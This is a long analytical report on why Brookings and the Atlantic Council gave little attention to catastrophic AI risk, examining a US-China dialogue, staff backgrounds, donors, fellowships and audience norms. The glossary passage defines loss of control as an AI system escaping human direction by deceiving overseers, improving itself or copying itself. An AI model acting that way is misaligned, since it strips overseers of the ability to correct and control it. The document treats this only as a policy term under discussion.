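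The dialogue grew out of the same fear of an arms race that drives much of the rivalry. Meserole, who helped start it, said breakthroughs such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had alarmed people in both capitals. He worried that two countries building military AI without talking to each other could end up in a war neither wanted. He also noted that rules for nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and then spread.

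The participants had to find ways to discuss war with people they did not trust. They kept the early meetings private, and each team wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful things they did, because they showed each side that the other understood the dangers, which removed one excuse for cutting corners. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI accident could have happened to either country. In some games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a mistake from becoming a war.

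The teams also found that they used the same words differently. By the ninth round, in February 2024, the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two sides had agreed on joint interpretations of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The first six terms they discussed that month were mostly about weapons and autonomy. In February 2025, they exchanged definitions of nine terms about AI risk, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records.

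The American definitions are in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which its editors have updated twice. Three of them bear directly on catastrophe:

- Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's people, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable.
- Existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world.
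- Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them, improves itself or copies itself.

The first two definitions are precise but odd. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people, spread evenly across the world, and harmed no one else would not count as catastrophic, because it would kill only about 0.6 per cent of the population. A disaster that permanently injured a fifth of humanity would count as existential even if civilisation recovered, but most people who study existential risk don't use the term that way.

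The definition of loss of control is closer to what AI safety researchers worry about, and it came from people who study rivalry with China. Concern about that rivalry therefore cannot by itself explain why the Atlantic Council's commission wrote so little about losing control of AI. The commission aimed to keep the United States ahead, while the dialogue aimed to prevent an unwanted war, so they asked different questions about the same technology.

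The dialogue later moved further towards catastrophic risk. At the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants discussed loss of control, the misuse of AI by non-state groups, its effects on nuclear and biological security, and ways to align AI systems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

The talks' effect on what governments did is harder to judge. The teams had agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said at the Brookings webinar that the participants were proud of this. But the two governments had also held official talks on AI in May 2024, and a Chinese speaker had supported human control at the United Nations in 2023, so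 the presidents might have agreed anyway.

The participants could not speak for their armed forces, and Xiao said that tension between the two countries had slowed the work. The teams published separate glossaries, which clarify disagreements but commit nobody to anything. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted that current methods would lead to general intelligence. Schneider replied that leaders' beliefs mattered more than the correct definition, because a leader who thinks a system is generally intelligent may let it make decisions about war.

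In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart a government dialogue on AI. Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, said afterwards that he wanted both guardrails and a continued American advantage, and acknowledged the tension between the two, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hegseth*. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the Biden administration's one attempt at such talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. He thought AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure were the most promising subject for the next attempt. Edelman added biological terrorism, which he said Chinese experts also feared, but he was unsure whether the two presidents could discuss anything so sensitive.

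## The explanation from staff backgrounds

Someone who has spent a career regulating telephone companies will probably see AI as an industry that needs a regulator, and someone who has worked on counterterrorism will probably ask what enemies could do with it. Either could leave out the idea of a catastrophe without rejecting it. If an institution also tends to hire people its current staff know and can judge, the next group of scholars will notice much the same problems as the last. This explanation doesn't require bad faith, but it is easy to overrate, because with hindsight anyone can find a link between a scholar's CV and what the scholar wrote.

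### Who worked on AI

The table covers fifteen people at the two institutions who worked on AI or ran a unit that deals with it. It includes the heads of the main units and a few less senior researchers, so it is not a random sample. Most of the details come from biographies, CVs and announcements that the institutions published. Alex Engler's come from Tech Policy Press' *Alex Engler* and Coursalytics' *Alex Engler*, which reproduces his Brookings biography.

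| Person | Institution | Training | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrell West, former head of Governance Studies | Brookings | Doctorate in political science | Professor at Brown University |
| Nicol Turner Lee, head of the Center for Technology Innovation | Brookings | Doctorate in sociology | Research on minorities' access to broadband and media |
| Tom Wheeler, writer on AI regulation | Brookings | Ohio State University, subject not given | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC); head of two telecommunications trade associations |
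| Chris Meserole, head of the AI initiative until 2023 | Brookings | Divinity degrees, then a doctorate in political science | Research fellowships at Brookings |
| Jessica Brandt, policy director of the AI initiative | Brookings | Master's in public policy | Alliance for Securing Democracy |
| Elham Tabassi, head of the AI initiative since 2025 | Brookings | Master's in electrical engineering | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
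| Kyle Chan, China Center | Brookings | Postdoctoral research in a sociology department | Adjunct researcher at RAND |
| Alex Engler, Governance Studies | Brookings | Not given | Data scientist in policy organisations |
| Chinasa Okolo, Center for Technology Innovation | Brookings | Doctorate in computer science | AI governance work with the African Union |
| Graham Brookie, head of the Technology Programs | Atlantic Council | American University, subject not given | White House and National Security Council |
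| Tess deBlanc-Knowles, senior director of the Technology Programs | Atlantic Council | Master's in security studies | National Security Commission on AI, White House science office |
| Trisha Ray, GeoTech Center | Atlantic Council | Master's in security studies | Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank |
| David Bray, first head of the GeoTech Center | Atlantic Council | Doctorate from a business school | Federal bioterrorism programme, intelligence, FCC |
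| Trey Herr, former head of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative | Atlantic Council | Doctorate in political science | Security strategist at Microsoft |
| Coley Felt, GeoTech Center | Atlantic Council | Master's in global security | Research on technology policy and disinformation |

Three of the fifteen (West, Meserole and Herr) have doctorates in political science, and four more have master's degrees in public policy or security. Five had been federal officials: Wheeler, Tabassi, Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and Bray. None of the biographies mentions a law degree, but that is partly because of who is on the list. It does not include Cameron Kerry, a former general counsel of the Commerce Department, who ran a Brookings forum on international AI cooperation with Engler and Joshua Meltzer, according to ITIF's *Alex Engler*.

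Only Okolo's biography shows a degree centred on AI. Tabassi trained as an engineer before working on machine learning and computer vision at NIST. Engler had been a data scientist for a decade. Meserole was a political scientist, but he used machine-learning engineers' programming tools, which he listed in Brookings' *Chris Meserole* (2020). All four worked at Brookings. None of the six Atlantic Council biographies mentions training in machine learning, although Bray had run large computer systems for the government.

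### How well training predicts the work

The best-known Brookings authors wrote about AI in ways that closely fit their backgrounds. Before *Turning Point*, West had written *Digital Medicine*, *Digital Schools* and *Going Mobile*, and he treated AI much as he had treated those technologies, as something governments should encourage sector by sector and regulate where it did damage. Turner Lee had developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities. Her focus later shifted from people left out by technology to those treated unfairly by algorithms, and in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, she launched an AI Equity Lab at Brookings.

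The Atlantic Council's staff also fit this explanation. Brookie's longest job in government was advising the president's top aide for homeland security and counterterrorism. DeBlanc-Knowles had directed research at a federal commission on AI and national security. She had also already worked for the Atlantic Council as its chief of staff, according to IAPP's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*.

A lack of technical knowledge does not explain the pattern, however. Okolo wrote her dissertation partly on how health workers in rural India understood AI, and came to Brookings to study how poorer countries govern it. Engler wrote about auditing hiring algorithms. Both worked on present harms, though they understood the technology better than most think-tank scholars. People can know how a neural network works and still disagree about whether one might escape human control.

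Bray's career fits the explanation even less well. He was the technology chief of the federal bioterrorism programme during the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003, so he had seen how a government copes with a threat of mass death. If staff experience determined what a think tank studied, his center would have been a likely place for work on AI catastrophes. Yet the first GeoTech Commission, which reported about a year and a half after he took the job, gave advanced AI no separate treatment. It did cover global health, but it would probably have done so during a pandemic no matter who was in charge.

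Training is also a better guide to a scholar's subject than to their conclusions. Chan studies Chinese industrial policy, and his expertise made him more sceptical of the AI race. Ray, who has a security studies degree, co-wrote the 2023 article about the Bletchley summit with Wendy Hall. In November 2025 Ray argued that India should put safety "front and center" at its own AI summit, as DFRLab's *Trisha Ray* records. She linked safety to trust, inclusion and empowerment, which is closer to Hall's sense of the word than to fears about frontier models. Even so, she asked for more attention to safety than her training would suggest.

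### Meserole leaves and Tabassi arrives

Meserole's career allows a better test, because he changed employers while his training stayed the same. His CV, Brookings' *Christopher O. Meserole* (2021), lists publications mostly on digital authoritarianism, disinformation and terrorism. On October 25, 2023, the Frontier Model Forum named him its first director, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023). His new job was to promote research on frontier model safety and identify good practice for the companies that build the models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* also announced a fund of more than $10 million, mainly for ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. Meserole's training as a political scientist with two divinity degrees evidently did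 not prevent him from working on frontier safety full time once he was employed to do it.

The forum may have chosen him because he already cared about the subject. *Meet Chris Meserole*, its profile of him, separates the Brookings initiative's research on bias, inequality and democratic legitimacy from "his own work" on protecting large AI systems against accidents and misuse. An industry safety body has an obvious reason to stress that side of its director's past, and his 2021 CV barely shows it. But his part in the Tsinghua talks and his call in July 2023 for tests of dangerous capabilities support the forum's account. If that account is right, someone interested in AI accidents led Brookings's AI initiative, yet most of its work was on other subjects. He coordinated scholars employed by other programmes, so his own interests had limited influence on its research.

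Brandt, his policy director, better illustrates how people carry their training and interests from job to job. She studied foreign interference and disinformation at Brookings, then left to run the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which leads American intelligence agencies' work on those subjects, according to ODNI's *Director, Foreign Malign Influence Center*.

Tabassi began work on March 10, 2025, more than sixteen months after Meserole's move. She had joined NIST in 1999 as a bench scientist. There she invented a measure of fingerprint image quality that became a global standard, and was lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In Brookings' announcement (2025), Cecilia Rouse said that Tabassi would help decision-makers to build a "safer, more secure, and trustworthy future".

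She had also been chief technology officer of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that President Biden set up at NIST, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Brookings had therefore hired someone with direct experience of government work on frontier models. It left this post out of both its announcement and her biography, which list many others. Brookings published the announcement ten days after President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but any political motive for the omission is a guess.

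The evidence that she changed Brookings' output is thin. The initiative's aims now include "approaches and standards" for transparency and accountability, which are natural priorities for someone from a standards agency, but they apply as much to bias audits as to tests of frontier models. Even with an engineer running it, the initiative could still draw on the specialists Washington had always supplied for its events. In March 2026 she moderated Brookings' *A Conversation with Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026), where the panel consisted of a law professor, the general counsel of the website Lawfare, a political scientist from RAND and Thomas Wright of Brookings' security center.

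The timing makes her influence harder to isolate. Brookings published its sceptical essay on existential risk four months after she arrived. The larger change came in September 2026, eighteen months into her tenure and within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. News from the laboratories explains that timing much better than the arrival of a new director. Her knowledge may have affected how well Brookings responded. In June, for example, she doubted that voluntary testing could stop a release.

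### The Horizon fellowships

People worried about catastrophic AI risk got around ordinary hiring by having an outside funder pay the salaries. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supported fifteen fellows, ten working on AI and five on biosecurity, in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and published a list of them. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme, which became the Horizon Fellowship.

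Fellows who start work in 2027 will first train part time from January to March, partly in how the federal government works and how to write a memo, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They then choose which offices to approach, and Horizon provides introductions and interview practice. The host gets a specialist for one or two years without having to pay them, and a 1970 law allows the same arrangement inside the government.

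In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the donor adviser Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements and reported that everyone who had finished Horizon's fellowship was still in policy or public service. By late 2025 Horizon had put nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

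Critics first drew wide attention to the programme in a 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Each of the three senators leading AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, which funded the fellows, had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws in which their funder had a stake. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias and privacy and require licences that only the largest companies could afford. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University objected that the influence was "all kind of hidden".

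Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, replied that it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular congressional offices. He said he hoped the government would one day have enough experts of its own to make such fellowship programmes unnecessary. Other non-profits, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for similar fellows. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered the charge of favouring big companies by pointing out that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most.

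The denial about screening is only partly reassuring. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. A programme also doesn't need to test beliefs if most applicants already care about the subject. But some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments, and hosts decide what fellows do. Two of the fellows Horizon profiled worked on export controls, which also appeal to people mainly worried about China.

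Brookings took part from the start. It hosted two of the seven AI fellows whom the 2022 programme placed in think tanks, as many as Carnegie and more than anyone else. The Atlantic Council hosted none of that class, though later classes may have included some. If the critics were right about what fellows do, Brookings should have gained two advocates for work on catastrophe. Neither fellow's work there looks like that:

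- **Joseph Keller** had a doctorate in cognitive science and joined the Foreign Policy program. In Brookings' *Joseph Barrington Keller* (2022), his CV, he described research on how democracies could coordinate on AI, how AI policy affects poorer countries, and how diplomacy on AI and on climate change could support each other.
- **Siddarth Srinivasan**, a computer scientist, joined Economic Studies. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, examined watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer builds into what a model produces. A language model might slightly favour certain words, for example, so that a detector can check whether they turn up too often. He concluded that watermarks could identify most AI-generated content from popular models but would not stop a determined person.

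Srinivasan thanked three other members of the 2022 class for comments, so the fellows did form a network. But his report was about deception and trust in media, which Brookings scholars had covered for years. He worked in the Center on Regulation and Markets, according to Brookings' *Siddarth Srinivasan*. The center had published Korinek and Balwit's alignment paper shortly before the fellows arrived, so its interest in advanced AI came before the fellowship.

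### Hiring can follow the agenda

The whole explanation has the same problem of order. Brookings had decided what it wanted from an AI director before it chose Tabassi. Its advertisement, which Teal's *American Council Of Engineering Companies* reproduces under the wrong employer's name, described an initiative focused on "responsible AI policy and development". When Turner Lee became head of the Center for Technology Innovation in July 2020, the announcement, *Nicol Turner Lee named as new director*, presented her as a specialist in equitable access to technology. She had already published the center's main report on algorithmic bias. Brookings was promoting her for work it already valued, so her background can hardly have caused its interest in that work. Chan joined a China center, which would be expected to hire someone who studied China.

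Staff members' backgrounds still matter after they are hired. West had worked at Brookings for more than a decade when he and Allen published *Turning Point*, and a scholar with a long record on digital government is unlikely to drop that subject because an Oxford philosopher has written about superintelligence. Staff can therefore keep an old agenda after the original reasons for it have weakened, which would help to explain a delay. It does not explain why Frederick Kempe changed the question he asked about AI within six months, or why West hosted a discussion of existential risk in 2026, when his academic training was the same as in 2020.

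Proving that staff determine an institution's agenda would require a case where one person's interests led it to take up a topic it had not planned to cover. The closest example is Anton Korinek, who brought first alignment and then extinction risk to Brookings' Economic Studies program. But the program's Center on Regulation and Markets had to agree to publish his paper and host his debate, so his colleagues may already have wanted to cover both topics.

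## The explanation from donors

Donors could have influenced the two institutions' work on AI by telling authors what to conclude, or by paying for some projects and not others. Even without being asked, authors could also have avoided subjects that might annoy a company or government that helped pay their salaries. There is good evidence that donors affected which AI projects Brookings could pursue, but little that they dictated what its scholars concluded.

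If a donor dictated conclusions, there might be an altered draft, a letter of complaint or a scholar who lost their job. If donors decide which projects exist, work on a subject should grow after a grant arrives and shrink when the money runs out, whatever the authors conclude. Self-censorship is the hardest to prove because the articles were never written. The best evidence would be testimony from people who held back, or a pattern of scholars criticising technology companies in general but sparing the ones that fund their employer.

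### Who gives, and how much

Both institutions publish their donors' names with a range for the size of each gift. The table, drawn from Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) and the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), shows donors with an obvious interest in AI, military technology or rivalry with China.

| Donor | Brookings, year to June 2025 | Atlantic Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
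| Amazon | $500,000–$999,999 | $500,000–$999,999 from Amazon Web Services, plus $100,000–$249,999 from Amazon.com |
| Google | Not listed | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Meta | $250,000–$499,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Microsoft | $100,000–$249,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Nvidia | Not listed | $50,000–$99,999 |
| Northrop Grumman | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Lockheed Martin | $25,000–$49,999 | $100,000–$249,999 |
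| British government | $250,000–$499,999 | $500,000–$999,999, plus $100,000–$249,999 |
| Taiwan's office in Washington | $250,000–$499,999 | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Embassy of the United Arab Emirates | Not listed | $1 million or more |
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Not listed | $1 million or more |

Big technology companies pay for only a small part of Brookings's work. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer Qualcomm together gave it between $950,000 and $2 million, less than 2 per cent of its spending that year. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave at least $500,000 in the following six months, according to Brookings (2026). Neither Brookings nor the Atlantic Council listed OpenAI or Anthropic as a donor.

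A small share of the whole budget could still be a large share of the money for AI. A gift of $500,000 would make a big difference to the AI initiative, which shared $1.6 million with Brookings' other cross-programme initiatives. The donor lists don't show where each gift went. Brookings tells Congress that some contributions may relate to the subjects its scholars testify about, but it doesn't match donors to scholars.

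Brookings also lets some donors stay anonymous, though not companies or governments. Twelve anonymous donors each gave $100,000 or more, for a total of at least $5.25 million, which is more than twice the most that the four technology companies could have given. One of them could be an investor with a fortune in AI shares.

In 2024 the Atlantic Council received at least $2.53 million from Pentagon contractors, nearly 4 per cent of its revenue and more than any other think tank that discloses its donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank and opposes what it considers an overly militarised American foreign policy. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* ranks the Atlantic Council first for money from foreign governments between 2019 and 2023, with $20.8 million, and Brookings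 second, with $17.1 million.

Those governments want different things from American AI policy, so a scholar who tried to please them all would not know which danger to put first. Taiwan has good reason to want Washington to worry about China. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, and the Emirates develop their own models and want American chips.

### Dictated conclusions

The best-known reports of donors interfering at these institutions did not concern AI. In 2014 Eric Lipton, Brooke Williams and Nicholas Confessore reported in the *New York Times* on foreign money in think tanks. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow at Brookings' center in Qatar, told them he had learned in his job interview that he could not criticise the Qatari government in his papers. Qatar was then one of Brookings' largest donors.

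The reporters also wrote that Bahaa Hariri, whose donation had helped create the Atlantic Council's Middle East center, complained to the council. The center's director, Michele Dunne, had urged Washington to suspend military aid to Egypt. She left four months after the complaint, which suggests pressure but does not prove that she left because of it. Hariri was still a donor in 2025, when he gave the council at least $500,000.

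In 2016, Lipton and Williams reported that Brookings had promoted a San Francisco redevelopment by Lennar, a housebuilder that gave it $400,000, and had made a Lennar executive a senior fellow. Brookings denied that donors shaped its research.

Internal documents and interviews like these can show how one arrangement worked, but not how common such arrangements are, because reporters look for suspicious ones. Even when a think tank is known to have changed a text, the reason can be unclear. The Signal (2025) described how the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, dropped a call for specific penalties against Saudi Arabia and published a vaguer recommendation to "reassess" the relationship. The Emirates, a Saudi partner, were among the center's main donors, but The Signal left open whether that was a coincidence.

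The closest thing to such a case in AI is Brookings's July 2025 essay on existential risk. In a note at the end, Brookings discloses that Meta is a "general, unrestricted donor" and denies that any donation influenced the conclusions. An unrestricted gift is not earmarked for a project, so Meta did not commission the essay through it.

The essay does say that Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known scientist, probably had the best summary of the prospects for general intelligence, which he thought would take years and maybe decades. That conclusion suited Meta, since policymakers who think a danger is remote have less reason to regulate the companies that might cause it.

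But LeCun had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and anyone making this argument would probably have cited him. The author also relied on a survey of researchers and on a philosopher with no obvious tie to the company. Parts of the essay were awkward for Meta. It told policymakers that superintelligence was a remote prospect, less than two weeks after Mark Zuckerberg had announced a new laboratory to build it. Meta's gift was less than half a per cent of Brookings' spending. The note discloses a possible conflict of interest, and readers should know about it, but everything in the essay can be explained without Meta's money.

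### The Atlantic Council's commissioners

Companies were more directly involved in the council's 2026 report on AI, because their employees sat on the commission behind it. The commission had 21 members, including two co-chairs, and 14 of them worked for technology companies: Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, AMD, Cisco, Salesforce, Snowflake, Atlassian, Arista Networks, Siemens USA and Accenture Federal Services. Another four held posts at the council, and the other three came from a law firm, a consultancy and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

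The Atlantic Council said the commission brought together leaders from government, industry and academia. Four members of Congress were honorary co-chairs, but no commission member was listed with a university. The commission also included no one from a trade union, a civil rights group or an organisation founded to study AI safety.

Seven of the 14 companies, or their parent companies, gave the council a total of between $1.45 million and $3.1 million in 2025. The other seven, including Anthropic, were not on the donor list, so a company evidently did not have to give cash to get a seat.

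The council published the report under its Intellectual Independence Policy on sponsored work, and its experts and contributors wrote the chapters. But a policy about donations does little to limit what a donor's employee can do as a commissioner. Commissioners are expected to guide a report, and the council thanked them for guidance that "shaped this report".

Many of the recommendations would help the members' employers, but others could cost them money. The commission supported export controls on chips that Nvidia and AMD sell, although it wanted the controls to be "calibrated", a term that a chip company could accept.

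Anthropic's seat on the commission is harder to reconcile with the theory that companies wanted silence about catastrophe. Its chief executive and some of its researchers warn of catastrophic risk in public, yet the commission wrote almost nothing about losing control of AI. Perhaps Anthropic's representative did not raise the subject, or the council had already settled the scope. The commission may also have left out the question because it sought consensus among Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, whose leaders disagreed about it. In that case, the choice of members would explain the omission better than the donations.

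### Grants for particular subjects

There is better evidence that donors choose projects, because some foundations publish what their grants are for. The MacArthur Foundation's *Brookings Institution* lists five grants for work wholly or partly about AI:

| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $44,000 | A meeting on the civil rights implications of national AI strategy |
| 2022 | $40,000 | An anti-racist framework for AI |
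| 2023 | $500,000 | The Center for Technology Innovation, including its work on AI governance, bias and the digital divide |
| 2025 | $500,000 | The same center, with a focus on equitable technology policy and marginalised communities |
| 2025 | $2 million | The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative |

None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control. The first four fit the present-harms frame closely, and they gave Nicol Turner Lee's center a reason to keep working on discrimination. But her report on algorithmic bias came out two years before the first of these grants, so MacArthur was funding more of the work Brookings was already doing.

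The $2 million grant could have more influence on the AI initiative, because $2 million over two years is a large sum for so small an office. MacArthur described five areas of work: governance and democracy, economic change, the benefits of AI, geopolitics, and "innovations and future capabilities". The last is broad enough to cover frontier AI. Elham Tabassi joined the September 2026 podcast on slowing AI development, so the grant evidently did not keep her from discussing the subject.

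The Ford Foundation paid for both of the older frames. Its *Core support for AI and labor initiative* records $400,000 approved in March 2025 for Brookings' work on AI and labour, and its *Core support for the Foreign Policy program* records $1.03 million approved a month later for recommendations on American policy towards China. Ford gave the Atlantic Council $250,000 for a different subject, secure open-source software, according to its *Core support to the Cyber Statecraft Initiative*. It seems to have funded each institution for what it was already good at. Such grants expand an existing agenda and help it last, but a new subject needs its own donor.

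### Money for work on catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy was the obvious donor for work on catastrophic risk. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explained that the funder wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in reducing catastrophic risks, but it also funded useful work by people with other motives.

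The only grant to Brookings found in the published records of Open Philanthropy and its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures, was unrelated to AI. Good Ventures' *Brookings Institution — Work on India and China* describes a $100,000 grant, made in June 2015, for research in India and China. Open Philanthropy expected private briefings from Brookings scholars and expected to publish little of what it learned. Donors can evidently pay for access to scholars without influencing their research. Open Philanthropy also paid for the two AI fellows who joined Brookings through its 2022 programme, but neither worked mainly on AI catastrophe.

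Other Washington institutions received far more for AI. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that RAND got $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. Georgetown's CSET got $42 million in 2021 on top of its original $55 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended $8.3 million over three years for AI policy work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, according to Good Ventures.

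Brookings could have sought such money. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment received $443,732 over two years for research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies, led by the China specialist Matt Sheehan. It won the grant through a request for proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. Brookings, like Carnegie, had scholars who worked on AI and China, but it received no similar grant. Open Philanthropy may have turned it down, but it is equally possible that nobody at Brookings applied.

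The sums also make it hard to blame a shortage of money alone. Carnegie's grant was about $222,000 a year, a tiny fraction of Brookings' net assets. Donors probably restrict the use of much of that wealth, but Brookings could have paid for one small project if its leaders had wanted to. The Atlantic Council had far smaller reserves, so it had less freedom to start work that nobody had offered to fund.

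The Atlantic Council did receive at least $1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. The council did not state the purpose, and Coefficient funds many causes besides AI, so the gift may be irrelevant. Meta's support fell from at least $1 million in the council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) to less than $250,000 two years later. Google's also fell, from at least $500,000 to below that amount.

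The council did show more interest in catastrophe in 2026, as a simple donor theory would predict after these changes, but the timing fits the news better because a grant could not have produced such a quick reaction. Frederick Kempe changed his emphasis within weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, and the council published its experts' views on a slowdown two days after the heads of the AI laboratories endorsed one.

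### What the funding tracker can test

The Quincy Institute's tracker is the most systematic source on think-tank funding, but it cannot establish whether donors influenced work on AI. Its researchers collect the donor lists that think tanks publish and add up the low end of each donation range, so their totals are minimums. The first version covered 50 think tanks, 18 of which disclosed almost nothing. By 2026 the tracker covered 75.

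The tracker counts money from foreign governments, the American government and large defence companies, including a few technology firms with Pentagon contracts, such as Palantir and IBM. It leaves out foundations and most of private industry, for lack of resources to analyse them, so it misses MacArthur, Ford and Open Philanthropy, the donors with the clearest record of choosing AI projects.

It also measures money, not what think tanks write. The Quincy Institute suggested that the donations might explain why so many think tanks backed the war with Iran in 2026. They might, but a defence company also has good reason to give to people who already share its views. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same scholars for years and compare their work before and after a donor arrived or left. Ideally, they would also track similar scholars elsewhere whose funding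 had not changed.

CNAS offers a rougher test of whether defence contractors' money discourages work on catastrophic risk. It ranked second to the Atlantic Council in money from contractors, with $6.6 million between 2019 and 2023, according to the Quincy Institute. Yet it also took several Open Philanthropy grants to study the dangers of advanced AI. One supported Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced systems, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. One think tank can't establish a rule, but CNAS shows that a think tank with contractor funding can still study catastrophic risk when another donor pays for the work.

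### What technology companies wanted

In 2023 many leaders of technology companies wanted people to talk about AI catastrophe, which is a problem for the theory that the companies paid for silence about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement, and so did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. LeCun at Meta was on the other side, so a Brookings scholar who hoped to please both Microsoft and Meta had no safe position.

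Some critics suspected the companies of promoting fear of catastrophe. Altman had asked Congress for the kind of licences that Deborah Raji and others expected would protect the largest companies, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". If the critics were right, companies that hoped for licences should have wanted Brookings to write more about catastrophe.

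The same companies had reason to dislike much of what Brookings did write. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, cited Turner Lee's report on algorithmic bias in a complaint about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission. Brookings listed the citation among its achievements in its annual report. In 2026 Tom Wheeler attacked the companies' control over their own oversight while Brookings was taking money from Amazon and from Google's charitable arm. These examples don't suggest that scholars were sparing their employer's donors.

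A more careful donor theory would be based on the proposed remedies. A bias impact statement requires some paperwork from a company, while a pause or a compulsory licence could stop it from selling its main product. This difference would explain why a company might tolerate the 2019 report on bias, but not why Brookings published Wheeler's demands for binding rules. By September 2026 the heads of the biggest laboratories were themselves asking for a slowdown.

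Donors' interests match the output best at the Atlantic Council. Defence companies gain when Washington buys more military AI, and cloud companies gain when it wants more data centres and wants allies to use American technology. Both had good commercial reasons to support an institution that wanted the United States to lead. But the council took up that cause in 1961, decades before any of these companies had AI to sell, so they more likely chose it for its views than shaped them.

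## The explanation from audience and the norm of policy relevance

A Senate aide can act on a think tank's memo about an agency's budget but can do little with one arguing that machines may one day escape human control, even if the memo is right. Scholars who choose subjects with that aide in mind will tend to avoid problems that no agency, statute or pending bill addresses, whatever they privately think of the danger.

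### Why think tanks write for people who can act

Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, pointed out that think tanks have little except expertise and ideas to help them win support and influence. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, also publishes research, but it gets most of its influence from its millions of members. Rich argued that because think tanks have no voters behind them, they need access to decision-makers and credibility, which depends on looking independent of financial interests.

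Access helps little if the research arrives late. In *Policy Influence*, a later chapter of the book, Rich described how Paul Weyrich, who worked for a Republican senator, received a careful analysis of the supersonic transport programme in 1971, days after the Senate had voted on it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had deliberately delayed the analysis to avoid affecting the vote. Weyrich and his friend Edwin Feulner were so frustrated that they helped found the Heritage Foundation, which made informing congressional decisions central to its work.

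Brookings adapted to this kind of competitor. It hired a full-time publicist, told its researchers to write newspaper articles and invited journalists to weekly lunchtime lectures, according to a Columbia Journalism Review account of a book by the sociologist Thomas Medvetz. Medvetz places think tanks where academia, politics, the media and business meet, and argues that they need some standing in all four. On Think Tanks concludes from this that an institution may lose one kind of standing by pursuing another. A scholar who spends four years on a book about the goals of future machines might impress professors but finish too late to inform the relevant votes.

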